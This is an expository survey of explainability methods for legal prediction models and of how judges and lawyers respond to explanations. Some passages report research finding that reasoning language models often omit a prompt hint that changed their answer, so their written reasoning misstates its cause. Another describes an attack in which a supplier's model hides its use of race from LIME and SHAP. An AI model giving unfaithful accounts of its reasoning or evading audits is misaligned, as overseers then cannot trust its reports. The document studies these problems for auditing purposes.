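In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) used influence functions to compare models with the European Court of Human Rights. They argue that precedent is a natural form of explanation because lawyers already know how to assess it, whereas no accepted legal theory explains how individual words affect a result.

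They sorted earlier cases in three ways:

- An applied precedent had the same outcome as the new case, and a distinguished precedent had a different one.
- A positive precedent found a breach of the law, and a negative precedent rejected the claim of a breach.
- A cited precedent appears in the court's reasoning, while a claimed precedent is any earlier case in which the applicant relied on the same articles of the Convention.

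A program assigned these labels from citations and outcomes. It did not analyze how the court used each case, so a case the court cited only on a side issue could still count as "applied".

The researchers trained four models on the facts of more than 8,000 cases. The "simple" models predict only whether each article was breached. The "joint" models also separate claims that failed from articles that nobody relied on. For each new case, the researchers ranked the training cases by influence and compared the ranking with the precedents, using Spearman's correlation. A value of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The four columns on the right are for claimed precedents.

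| Model | F1 | All precedents | Applied, positive | Applied, negative | Distinguished, positive | Distinguished, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.037 | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 0.027 | −0.026 | −0.023 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

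The highest correlation, 0.18, is for earlier breaches that match a breach in the new case. The models made almost no use of distinguished precedents, which judges need when a case looks like an earlier one but should end differently. The most accurate model followed precedent less closely than the least accurate one, so a better F1 score does not indicate that a model reasons more like a judge.

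For the cases that judges cited, no correlation was above 0.013, partly because the measure stays low when judges cite very few of the available cases. If a judge cited three of 8,000 earlier cases and a model ranked exactly those three highest, the correlation would still be only about 0.03. The same effect lowers the other figures to some extent, especially for the rarer kinds of precedent. Valvoda and Cotterell report that a separate measure confirmed the trends, so they are probably right that models use precedent differently from judges, though the raw correlations overstate the difference.

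They also tested whether the models might be following precedents that supported their own wrong answers. When they relabelled the precedents by each model's predictions, the overall correlation fell to between 0.007 and 0.032. So the models' mistakes do not seem to explain the mismatch.

Influence scores are also hard to compare with judges' citations because the scores estimate what caused a model's output, while judges cite cases to justify a result and may have found those cases after starting from a hunch. The mismatch therefore does not prove that judges reach their decisions through precedent and models don't. It still means that a lawyer should not treat a model's most influential training cases as legal authority for its prediction.

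These models are also much weaker than current language models, which can be given legal sources along with the case. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested seven language models on 13 human rights cases about freedom of assembly. In some tests, a search program added passages from the Court's guide that resembled the case. In others, it added material from a map of the legal questions and the precedents that illustrate them. These additions brought the models' predictions and reasons significantly closer to the Court's. The newer models may have been trained on some of these judgments, but the researchers also tested two that could not have been.

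This design records what the model received, so a lawyer can see the input, delete a passage and run the model again. If the answer stays the same, that passage was probably not essential, even if the model cited it.

### Prototypes

A prototype model makes predictions by measuring how close each new text is to a small set of representative training texts, called prototypes. *Prototype-Based Interpretability for Legal Citation Prediction* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) describes one that takes a passage from a court opinion and predicts which provision of the US Code, the main collection of federal statutes, the passage should cite.

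For each provision, the program gathers the training passages that cite it and clusters their embeddings. The real passage nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype if it is close enough. Otherwise, the program uses the centre itself, which doesn't correspond to any text. During training, the program moves the embeddings of passages closer to the prototypes of the provisions they cite and further from the others. A second version also compares passages with the text of the provisions.

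Using prototypes did not reduce accuracy much. With the 20 most-cited provisions, macro-F1 was 0.69 for an ordinary model, 0.69 with prototypes, and 0.73 with both prototypes and the provisions' text. With 45 provisions that lawyers considered relevant to legal arguments, the corresponding figures were 0.70, 0.69 and 0.66.

The prototypes' value as explanations is less certain. In an early trial, three legal experts looked at four examples and rated how relevant the cited provision was to the case, from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (highly relevant). The average rating was about 1.5. The experts blamed the low ratings on the choice of provisions, many of which concerned procedural matters such as legal fees. The researchers then removed the procedural provisions to create the set of 45.

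Much of the matching also seems to have relied on wording. When the researchers hid keywords from the provisions, macro-F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.43 on the 20 provisions, where most citations were procedural, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on the 45 provisions.

A lawyer should also ask whether each prototype is a real passage. When Luo and colleagues looked for prototypes in a model trained in the ordinary way, only one per provision was a real passage. The others were cluster centres, which nobody can read or distinguish from the case at hand.

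### Earlier cases that bind

Formal case-based reasoning starts from legal factors like those in the two-stage models. HYPO, an early program for trade-secret disputes, represented cases as sets of factors, as the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes. The philosopher John Horty later developed the "result model", which defines when an earlier case binds a new one. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) sets out, the new case must have the same outcome if it is at least as strong for the side that won. This means that it has every factor that helped the winner in the earlier case, and no factor against the winner that the earlier case lacked.

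Suppose a landlord won an eviction case. A program compares each of two new cases with that one by the cosine similarity of their yes/no factors.

| Case | Factors for the landlord | Factors for the tenant | Similarity to the earlier case | Does the earlier case bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case | Rent arrears, broken promise to pay | Disrepair, delayed benefits | – | – |
| New case A | Rent arrears, broken promise to pay, damage to the flat | Disrepair | 3/4 = 0.75 | Yes |
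| New case B | Rent arrears | Disrepair, delayed benefits, repayments begun | 3/4 = 0.75 | No |

Both new cases share three of their four factors with the earlier one, so both score 0.75. Every difference lowers the score equally, whichever side it helps. In case A, every difference helps the landlord, who won the earlier case on weaker facts. The differences in case B all help the tenant, so the court can decide either way.

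The result model also gives a reason that people can contest, which the 0.75 alone does not. The landlord in case A should win because the earlier landlord won even though that tenant's benefits were delayed. The tenant in case A had no such delay and also damaged the flat. The tenant's lawyer can see what would defeat that argument, such as proof that the tenant never broke a promise or evidence of repayments.

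Horty's "reason model" also takes account of the judge's stated reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines that reason as the factors the judge considered sufficient for the result. If the first judge held that rent arrears alone outweighed both of the tenant's factors, a later court would have to find for a landlord who relies only on arrears against a tenant who relies only on disrepair. Under the result model, that tenant could still avoid the precedent because the new case involves no broken promise.

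The method gives no answer for the many new cases, like case B, that are stronger than the precedent in some respects and weaker in others, or that differ from it only in favour of the side that lost. Precedents can also conflict, so that one requires a win and another a loss. A lawyer would then ask which decision is later or comes from the higher court. Yes/no factors also miss differences of degree, such as two months of arrears instead of ten, though *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* extends the approach to cover such differences.

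As in a two-stage model, misidentifying the factors can reverse the answer. The explanation is also faithful only if the program actually uses the earlier cases to decide, rather than finding a supporting precedent after a neural network has predicted the result.

### Can similar cases describe a whole model?

A list of similar cases explains at most one prediction. In the invented tribunal, a claimant with eight pages and no lawyer would receive a list of others with eight pages and no lawyer, most of whom probably lost. The list would be faithful to the model and easy to believe. But the claimant would not learn that "similar" referred only to page count and whether the person had a lawyer, and might assume that these people had similar claims.

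Even with thousands of such lists, an auditor would still have to work out what the neighbours had in common. Prototypes come closer to a whole-model explanation, because the model compares every case with a limited set of them. But the rule for measuring distance stays hidden in the embeddings. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common outcome among its closest neighbours, has this problem when it compares embeddings. Its neighbours explain each prediction faithfully, but nobody can say in general what makes two cases neighbours.

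Factor-based reasoning can describe a whole model because the same readable rule applies to every case. An auditor can read the list of factors, see which side each one favours, and object if representation or page count is among them.

Similar cases are more useful for finding inconsistent treatment. If a lawyer selects two cases that the law should treat alike and the model scores them very differently, someone should have to explain the gap. The expert in CK's case wanted a list of other scores, which could have helped with such comparisons.

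## Explanations of a single prediction

A claimant who scores 0.30 in the invented tribunal will want to know what in their own claim produced that number, and a list of similar cases answers this only indirectly. Most single-case methods answer it more directly by changing the claim, running the model again and comparing the two scores. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, have more than 100,000 academic citations between them. Different methods can give different explanations of the same score without any of them being wrong.

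### Shapley values

SHAP takes the gap between the model's average score and one case's score and divides it among the features. It is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts.

The tribunal's average score is 0.50, so for the claimant with eight pages and no lawyer there is a drop of 0.20 to divide. The program reveals the claimant's features one at a time. Until it reveals a feature, it averages over the values that other claimants have. There are two possible orders:

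- **Length first:** Claimants with eight pages average 0.50, because half score 0.70 and half score 0.30. Revealing the length therefore changes nothing, and revealing that there is no lawyer takes the score down to 0.30.
- **Representation first:** Claimants without a lawyer also average 0.50, so revealing this changes nothing, and the length takes the score down to 0.30.

Each feature gets 0 in one order and −0.20 in the other, which averages −0.10. The full explanation is 0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30. For any number of features, the rule is

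attribution = average over all orders of [v(features already revealed, plus this one) − v(features already revealed)]

where v is the average score given what the program has revealed. Nine features have 362,880 possible orders, so software usually works from a sample.

The attributions always add up to the right score, but they are easy to misread.

| Claimant | Score | Attribution to length | Attribution to representation |
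|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pages, no lawyer | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 pages, no lawyer | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 8 pages, lawyer | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0 pages, lawyer | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A lawyer would have raised the score of the claimant in the first row by 0.40, but that claimant might conclude that having no lawyer lowered it by only 0.10. Having no lawyer counts as +0.10 for the claimant in the second row, so the first claimant would also be wrong to conclude that the model penalises everyone without a lawyer.

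Like partial dependence plots, SHAP can create impossible cases, because it combines one person's features with other people's. A dishonest supplier can exploit this by building a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as race, on real people but switches to a harmless one when the input looks artificial. Rawal and colleagues repeated this attack on models for lending and criminal justice. In all but one of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the forbidden feature first in at most 5% of explanations.

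### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a surrogate model for one case. The program follows these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For text, this usually means deleting words at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the results, and present its largest weights as the explanation.

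The answer depends on how much the copies may differ from the original. Suppose the program uses only the claimant with eight pages and no lawyer (a score of 0.30), a copy with six pages (0.40) and a copy with a lawyer (0.70). The linear model that fits these three scores subtracts 0.05 for each page and adds 0.40 for a lawyer, which is right for this claimant. If the program counts all ten combinations of length and representation equally, the opposite effects cancel and both of the linear model's weights are zero.

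An expert witness who relies on LIME should therefore be able to say how wide the neighbourhood was and whether a different width would change the explanation. They should also run LIME more than once, because the copies are random. This can take a while. Rawal and colleagues report that, by default, LIME runs the model 5,000 times to explain one prediction and SHAP runs it 500 times.

### Attention weights, removed sentences and rationales

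Developers can read attention weights without extra runs of the model. When a transformer recalculates a token's embedding, these weights set how much it takes from each of the other tokens. The weights for each token add up to 1, and a developer can highlight the words that receive the most weight.

It is unclear what highlights like these mean, even though they look convincing. A transformer repeats the calculation in many layers, usually with several sets of weights in each. After the first layer, the embedding at the position of "dismissed" contains information from the words around it, so a large weight there could reflect any of them. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a word helped the claimant or the employer.

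Occlusion, which means removing a sentence and running the model again, is cruder but easier to interpret. Suppose a classifier gives a claim a 0.80 chance of failing. Without the sentence saying that the claim arrived a month late, the chance falls to 0.55, so the sentence contributed 0.25. But if two sentences mention the delay, deleting either one may change nothing, and the reader may wrongly conclude that the delay was irrelevant. The program can remove several sentences together, but a 30-sentence summary has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to test.

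Methods that extract rationales try to avoid this problem by searching for a set of passages that together account for the prediction. The reader then sees those passages from the case instead of a number for each word.

### Counterfactuals

The claimant with an eight-page statement and no lawyer has two obvious counterfactuals: having a lawyer would have raised the score to 0.70, and cutting the statement to two pages would have raised it to 0.60.

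Unlike the attributions of −0.10, these explanations describe what would really happen to the score, but someone has to choose between them. Programs usually look for the smallest change. There is no natural way to say whether cutting six pages is a smaller change than finding a lawyer, so whoever decides how to measure the changes largely decides what the claimant is told.

The claimant cannot tell from the SHAP attributions and the two counterfactuals whether the decision was right, because these explanations contain nothing about the merits of the claim or about errors in the model's training labels.

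The claimant also won't learn how the model treats other people. Writing less is good advice for this claimant, but if a represented claimant cut eight pages to two, their prediction would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. Someone would have to pool explanations from many claimants to discover that, and this claimant has only one.

A true reason can also be useless as advice when a decision has several independent grounds. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, and either fact alone bars them. A language model explained the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation is correct, but if the family reduced their assets and reapplied, they would still be refused because of the home.

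The general rule is that acting on an explanation can work only if the facts it cites include at least one changeable fact from every independent ground. Arunkumar V tested this on seven sets of rules, three of them for American benefits, housing and student aid. In six of the seven, no single ground was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had more than one. (These are shares of all possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants.)

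Twenty language models then wrote explanations. The strongest commercial models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of refusals with several grounds, while the weakest model did so in 23%. Of the nine models that were commercial or reasoned before answering, six fell below 80% when there were four or more grounds. Checking whether the cited reason was true barely helped identify the failures, but asking the models for every ground improved the results.

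Court decisions often give one sufficient reason and leave out others. A tribunal might dismiss a claim because the worker was not an employee, without mentioning that the claim was also late. A worker who appeals and proves they were an employee may then still lose because of the delay.

### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Since nobody can read a neural network's formula, researchers test explanations of it indirectly, and the two most common tests involve deleting text.

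Sufficiency tests whether the selected passages are enough to produce the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them. In the version that Namazov and colleagues use, p is the model's confidence in the answer it originally gave:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(passages alone))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the passages))

They then rescale both, using the model's confidence when all the text is blank:

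rescaled sufficiency = (sufficiency − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

rescaled comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / (1 − S₀)

Here S₀ is the sufficiency of a blank text, and higher scores are better for both measures. Suppose the model's confidence in a violation is 0.90 given the whole case, 0.80 given only the passages, 0.70 given the case without them and 0.50 given a blank text. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90 and S₀ is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, so the rescaled sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which rescales to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

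These tests can mislead because a judgment with most of its words missing is as unnatural as an 18-year-old defendant with 20 years of convictions. The model's confidence may fall because the text is strange, even if the missing words were not a reason for its prediction.

### Passages that a lawyer could not use

Namazov and colleagues used these measures to compare two methods of extracting rationales from human rights cases.

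The first method, MaRC, gives every token a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. It adjusts these values until the kept text preserves the prediction and the rest does not, favoring short, unbroken passages. The second, ISR, tries seven ways of scoring tokens, including LIME, attention and random numbers. For each case, it selects the passages that change the prediction most when hidden.

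The last two columns of the table give the classifier's F1 on the passages alone, which should be high, and on the text without them, which should be low. Its F1 on the full text was 0.77.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, passages alone | F1, without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
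| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scores far higher than the other methods on the first two measures, but this is less impressive because it searches for passages that do well on almost exactly those measures. Attention does no better than random selection on either measure, yet the classifier was nearly as accurate with the passages attention selected as with the full text. In another test, the researchers deleted the same share of tokens for each method and retrained the classifier. Attention did best, and ISR did better than MaRC.

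A supplier could therefore choose whichever measure makes its product look good. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open problem for the field, because each test depends on its own assumptions and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

The researchers also consulted two legal experts. The first read the facts of ten cases, five about fair trials and five about private and family life. This expert knew that the Court had found a violation in each case and marked the passages that supported the finding. The second expert saw only the passages, not the rest of the case, and found MaRC's neither supportive nor sufficient in seven of the ten cases and ISR's in nine.

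For *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR produced 25 fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", which the expert dismissed as random words. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them. These selections contained fewer words in total than MaRC's passages, and the researchers describe them as far more sufficient but give no figure.

The sample is too small to show that MaRC is better than ISR. The second expert noted that some passages stopped just before or after the key fact, so the classifier may sometimes have relied on a sensible sentence that the method cut in half. The study is good evidence against giving such passages to a litigant, but weaker evidence that the classifier ignores the law.

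The researchers hoped language models could replace the expert, because each expert assessment is expensive. The best of three open models scored 0.40 for agreement with the expert on sufficiency, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a range of uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models may do better, but testing this would require more than ten cases.

### Comparing explanations with the facts that courts cite

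Working with whole paragraphs avoids broken sentences. In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) scored each paragraph of the facts in human rights cases and compared the scores with the paragraphs the Court referred to in its reasoning.

They used two methods. Integrated gradients starts from a blank text, gradually turns it into the real one, and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each token along the way. Contrastive explanations look for what made the model predict one outcome rather than a particular alternative, such as "no violation" rather than "violation". The correlations with the Court's paragraphs ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, so there was almost no relationship.

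One case concerned a father's access to his child. The Court found that the proceedings had been fair, and the model predicted this correctly. The paragraph that the contrastive method ranked first was about the father's failure to submit documents, which supports the result and which the Court had cited. The paragraph it ranked second was about the child's carer refusing to cooperate with supervised meetings, which if anything supports the father. The paragraph that integrated gradients ranked first described the child being pleased to see him. A lawyer would agree that all three are relevant, but could not use them together to explain why the father lost.

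Staliūnaitė and colleagues then tried to erase legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case, to see if its predictions got worse. The changes were not statistically significant, so they concluded that the model does not depend on legal reasoning. I would not put much weight on this conclusion. F1 fell by as much as 0.26, a large drop, so the test may have had too few cases to reach significance. Their own detector also could not find many of the concepts even before they erased them.

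The model was also poor at recognising claims that failed, with an F1 of 0.17, so explanations of its predictions about them are unlikely to match the Court's.

Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, removed sentences instead. Three legal experts read 108 Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases in German, French and Italian, and marked the parts of the facts that supported or opposed the judgment. Using 74 of these cases, the researchers removed one to four sentences at a time and recorded whether the model's confidence rose or fell. They then checked whether the direction of the change matched the experts' labels.

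It rarely did. For supporting sentences, the F1 score was between 0.40 and 0.49 in French, but no higher than 0.27 in German and 0.20 in Italian. For opposing sentences, it was always below 0.04. But the scoring was harsh. Only the direction of the change counted, so a neutral sentence that changed the model's confidence even slightly was classed as "supporting" or "opposing". Almost 90% of the German removals involved neutral sentences, which would lower even a sensible model's scores.

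The comparison between models is more reliable, because they were all scored the same way. Adding machine-translated cases to one model's training data improved its predictions in all three languages, but its score for supporting sentences fell in German and French and rose slightly in Italian. A court that buys the more accurate of two models therefore can't assume that its explanations will be closer to a lawyer's.

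Santosh and colleagues also replaced the name of the lower court with that of another court. The name is about seven words in a text of 350, and it should not affect the merits of an appeal. Depending on the model and language, the swap changed up to 5% of predictions from approval to dismissal, and up to 5% from dismissal to approval. Interpreting this counterfactual test takes no expertise, and an appellant whose prediction changed would have an obvious complaint.

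### Explanations that change when the model does

An explanation's faithfulness depends on the model as well as the explanation method. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* describes a training penalty meant to make a human rights classifier less prone to stereotypes. Over five training runs, the penalty had no clear effect on accuracy or on the gaps between demographic groups, but the SHAP explanations became less faithful in every run.

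The study measures sufficiency as the change in the model's predicted probability when it is given only the highest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. With 5% of the tokens, the change grew from 0.128 to 0.170. A penalty based on randomly paired words had much the same effect, so the attempt to remove stereotypes was not the cause. An auditor who has approved a tool's explanations should test them again after the supplier retrains it, even if the accuracy figures haven't changed. A change in the explanations is not evidence that the model has become fairer.

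Rawal and colleagues propose a method, Rule of Thumb, that trains one simple model to predict the AI's outputs from real cases with random parts hidden. It never runs the AI on altered cases. A word is important if revealing it is expected to change the simple model's prediction a lot. They tested the method on a classifier for Indian appeals, using passages that law students had marked as important. The table shows how often each method would rank a marked passage above an unmarked one, adjusted for passage length.

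| Method | Agreement with the law students |
|---|---|
| Rule of Thumb | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

These figures measure plausibility, as Rawal and colleagues acknowledge, and the gap between the top two is small. The texts also included the court's own reasoning, where important passages are easier to spot. Rule of Thumb has a clearer advantage in speed. On an ordinary computer, it took 19 minutes to prepare and then explained each case almost instantly, while each SHAP explanation took about 22 minutes.

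Rule of Thumb also resisted the attack that fooled LIME and SHAP, ranking the forbidden feature first in at least 89% of explanations. But it finds features that predict the output, which may not be the features the model used. Rudin accused ProPublica of confusing the two in its claims about race and COMPAS. A regulator could use the method to decide where to look, but would need other evidence before accusing a supplier of using race.

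### Reasons written by language models

Language models can write explanations that read like judgments, and lawyers tend to like them. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether an Indian appeal succeeded and explains why under five headings, from the facts to the conclusion. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. The best, GPT-4o mini, scored 4.57 out of 5 for clarity, 4.37 for usefulness and 4.96 for how well the explanation connected the facts to the predicted outcome.

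The ratings are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to how the system reached its predictions. The system first predicts the outcome and then gives that prediction to the language model, which writes reasons to fit. About one prediction in five was wrong, and an explanation that argued persuasively for the wrong result could still earn a high mark for connecting the facts to it. The system also reads the court's reasoning and ruling, so it is largely summarising an existing decision rather than explaining a forecast, though a lawyer might still find that useful.

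Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, rather than justifying the answer afterwards. To test whether this reasoning reflects what produced the answer, researchers put a hint in the prompt and look at cases where it changes the answer. According to the research summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mention relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, though they are more faithful than models that don't reason first. In a court, the hint could be a clerk's note in the case file about the likely result.

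A model's written reasoning seems to be more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also evidence that a model can settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning that doesn't affect it. If this holds for legal work, the written steps of a complicated damages calculation may deserve more trust than a page of reasons for an easy dismissal.

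*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more positive results. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. These results are compatible with the experiments on hints, because an explanation can contain real information about how a model usually reaches its answers and still omit the deciding factor in a particular case.

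Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the legal authority. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private and family life, and then whether they violated Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The models had to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers across all the tests. On the human rights cases and a similar set from the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed in only 30% to 77% of cases.

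Some verdicts were right to stay the same, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. But some of the changes had nothing to do with the law. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, while changing the article changed 31% to 59%. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 22% of answers changed. This test is the weakest evidence, because the surrounding text still described the legal issue and a good lawyer might also have reached the same answer without the name.

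The models were fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and each test used 30 cases, so the exact percentages may not apply to the tools that courts are now trying. But the test is easy to repeat. A judge who receives a draft can remove the clerk's note, or replace the main authority with an irrelevant one, and ask for the draft again. If removing the note reverses the result, and the first draft never mentioned the note, then the note influenced that draft in a way that checking the citations would not have revealed.

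## What explanations do for the people who read them

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be of no use to the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers give it to some readers, withhold it from others and compare what they do. They may find any of four effects:

- **Better decisions:** readers get more cases right.
- **Faster decisions:** readers do the same work in less time.
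- **Justified trust:** readers rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.
- **Unjustified trust:** readers rely on it more whether or not it deserves it.

Better decisions do not prove that trust is justified. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 predictions right, and a lawyer accepts 70% of them at random and reverses the rest. The lawyer is then right 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 times. If an explanation persuades the lawyer to accept 90%, again at random, the lawyer is right 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 times. But the lawyer is no better at spotting the 20 wrong predictions, and now accepts 18 of them instead of 14. An experiment can detect this only if it includes wrong predictions and separately counts how often readers accept them.

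### Highlighting and the speed of legal work

*Scalable and explainable legal prediction* reports a trial in which 61 people decided disputes over internet domain names, with or without highlighting on the words that a neural network gave the most attention weight. Highlighting did not demonstrably improve their speed or accuracy.

The study could have missed a small improvement. If half the participants saw the highlighting, each group had about 30 people, which is enough to reliably detect only a large difference, roughly one in which the average person in the better group does better than three-quarters of the other group.

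However, attention weights probably offer little benefit in these disputes because they do not show which side a passage helps. If the highlighted passage describes the holder's sales through the website, the reader still has to decide whether those sales show a genuine business or an attempt to profit from confusion with the trademark.

Highlighting did save time in a different task. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which legal professionals checked machine-written summaries of complaints, the documents that start an American lawsuit. Those who saw highlighting on the complaint worked faster and trusted the summaries more. Highlighting may be better suited to this task than to deciding a dispute, because checking a summary mostly means finding the right passage. But they may also have worked faster because they checked less,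 and their greater trust is welcome only if the summaries were accurate.

### How highlighting affects reading

Nielsen and colleagues then studied the reading process. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools and randomly assigned them to see a machine-written summary either alone or with highlighting on the complaint. Each student answered questions about three complaints, which concerned race discrimination at work, fraud by a business partner and lawyers' fees from an earlier credit-reporting case. Students had no time limit, and the software recorded every second which lines were on the screen.

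Highlighting did not change the share of time students spent on each part of a complaint. The researchers compared what share of its total reading time each group had used by each point in the document. For all three complaints, the largest gap was about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Highlighting may have changed the order in which students read. In the fraud complaint, students with highlighting moved from beginning to end at a more even pace. The evidence is weak, because this pattern appeared in only one of the three complaints and the researchers chose the measure after looking at the plots. They also counted thousands of moments from the same readers as separate observations, which exaggerates the certainty. They did check that no single student had produced the result.

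The researchers take the unchanged time shares as a sign that lawyers need not hand over their judgment to the machine. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the students had ignored the highlighting. The software also could not tell whether students looked straight at the highlighted words, because the screen showed many lines at once. The steadier pace could mean that students skipped less, or that they went back less often to check something. The study reports no comparison of how many questions each group answered correctly, so it can't show whether either change would matter.

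### What judges did with counterfactuals

There appears to be no randomised experiment testing whether explanations of a model help practising judges make better decisions. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It is an interview study of eight sitting judges from two American states, all of whom already used the PSA, a pretrial risk tool.

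The judges read about invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa, along with the PSA's scores and the recommended release conditions. They thought aloud as they decided. They then saw counterfactuals, each changing one fact, such as the number of missed court dates, and giving the new recommendation. After that, they could revise their decision.

At first, the judges almost always thought the defendant's record had really changed, and some answered on that basis. Several were baffled that one set of changes made the recommendation stricter while another made it more lenient. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions. One said, "I'd just even be more firmly convinced I was right", although the counterfactuals contained no evidence for that.

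Poor instructions do not seem to explain why the judges did not use the counterfactuals. The last four judges had live training, and nearly all of them could explain what counterfactuals were, but they did not use them either. Yacoby and colleagues suspect legal training is responsible. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently on the day in question, but not what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The initial confusion is more worrying than the indifference, since a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could detain someone because of it.

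Eight judges are too few to represent the profession, and the results are weak evidence about the people a decision affects, who have more reason to care what would have changed the score. One judge suggested a sensible use for the explanations in court: finding the factor that made the difference and asking the lawyers about it. For example, an old missed court date might matter less if the defendant had since had treatment.

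Another judge might have benefited more from a whole-model explanation. The judge objected that a young defendant with no criminal record had scored 2 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest. The likely reason was the defendant's age, and anyone can look up how age affects the score in the PSA's published points.

Even a good explanation of a risk score may make little difference if the score has little effect on judges' decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence, including the first randomised field trial of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of mistaken release and mistaken restriction did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. The review finds no sign that judges rely too much on risk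 tools, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

The review's findings are somewhat reassuring about automation bias, but they cover only a few tools, nearly all American, and concern scores rather than explanations. The review also leaves out software that drafts documents. Disregarding a score takes much less effort than rewriting a finished draft, so these findings shouldn't reassure a court that is testing a drafting tool.

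Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held a focus group with UK judges about tools for their daily work. Asking judges what they want can help designers, but their answers may differ from what helps them, as the PSA interviews suggest. In those interviews, one judge claimed never to look at the recommendations, while others who said they concentrated on the facts also described deferring to the recommendations.

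### Whole-model and single-case explanations compared

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared explanations of a whole model with explanations of single cases, but they tested them on online workers rather than judges. They trained a simple model on the Broward County data and showed its predictions to more than 160 workers. Two styles of explanation described the whole model, one through the influence of each feature and the other through demographic groups. Two others described a single case, either by stating which changes would alter the prediction or by citing similar past cases.

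The model could be unfair in two ways. When the researchers trained it on the raw data, being Black raised a defendant's predicted risk, with a weight of 0.177. After they corrected the data, the weight was −0.036, close to zero. They also found 23 cases in the raw data where changing only the person's race changed the prediction.

Dodge and colleagues expected single-case explanations to be better at exposing the 23 cases. It is easy to notice a statement that the prediction would have been different if the defendant were of another race, but a reader with a list of weights has to work out that the defendant was close enough to the cut-off for race to matter. Dodge and colleagues conclude that different styles of explanation may expose different problems. People also found some styles less fair than others, and their existing opinions about algorithms affected how they reacted. The experiment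 measured whether people thought the model was fair, so it can't show which explanation would lead to better decisions.

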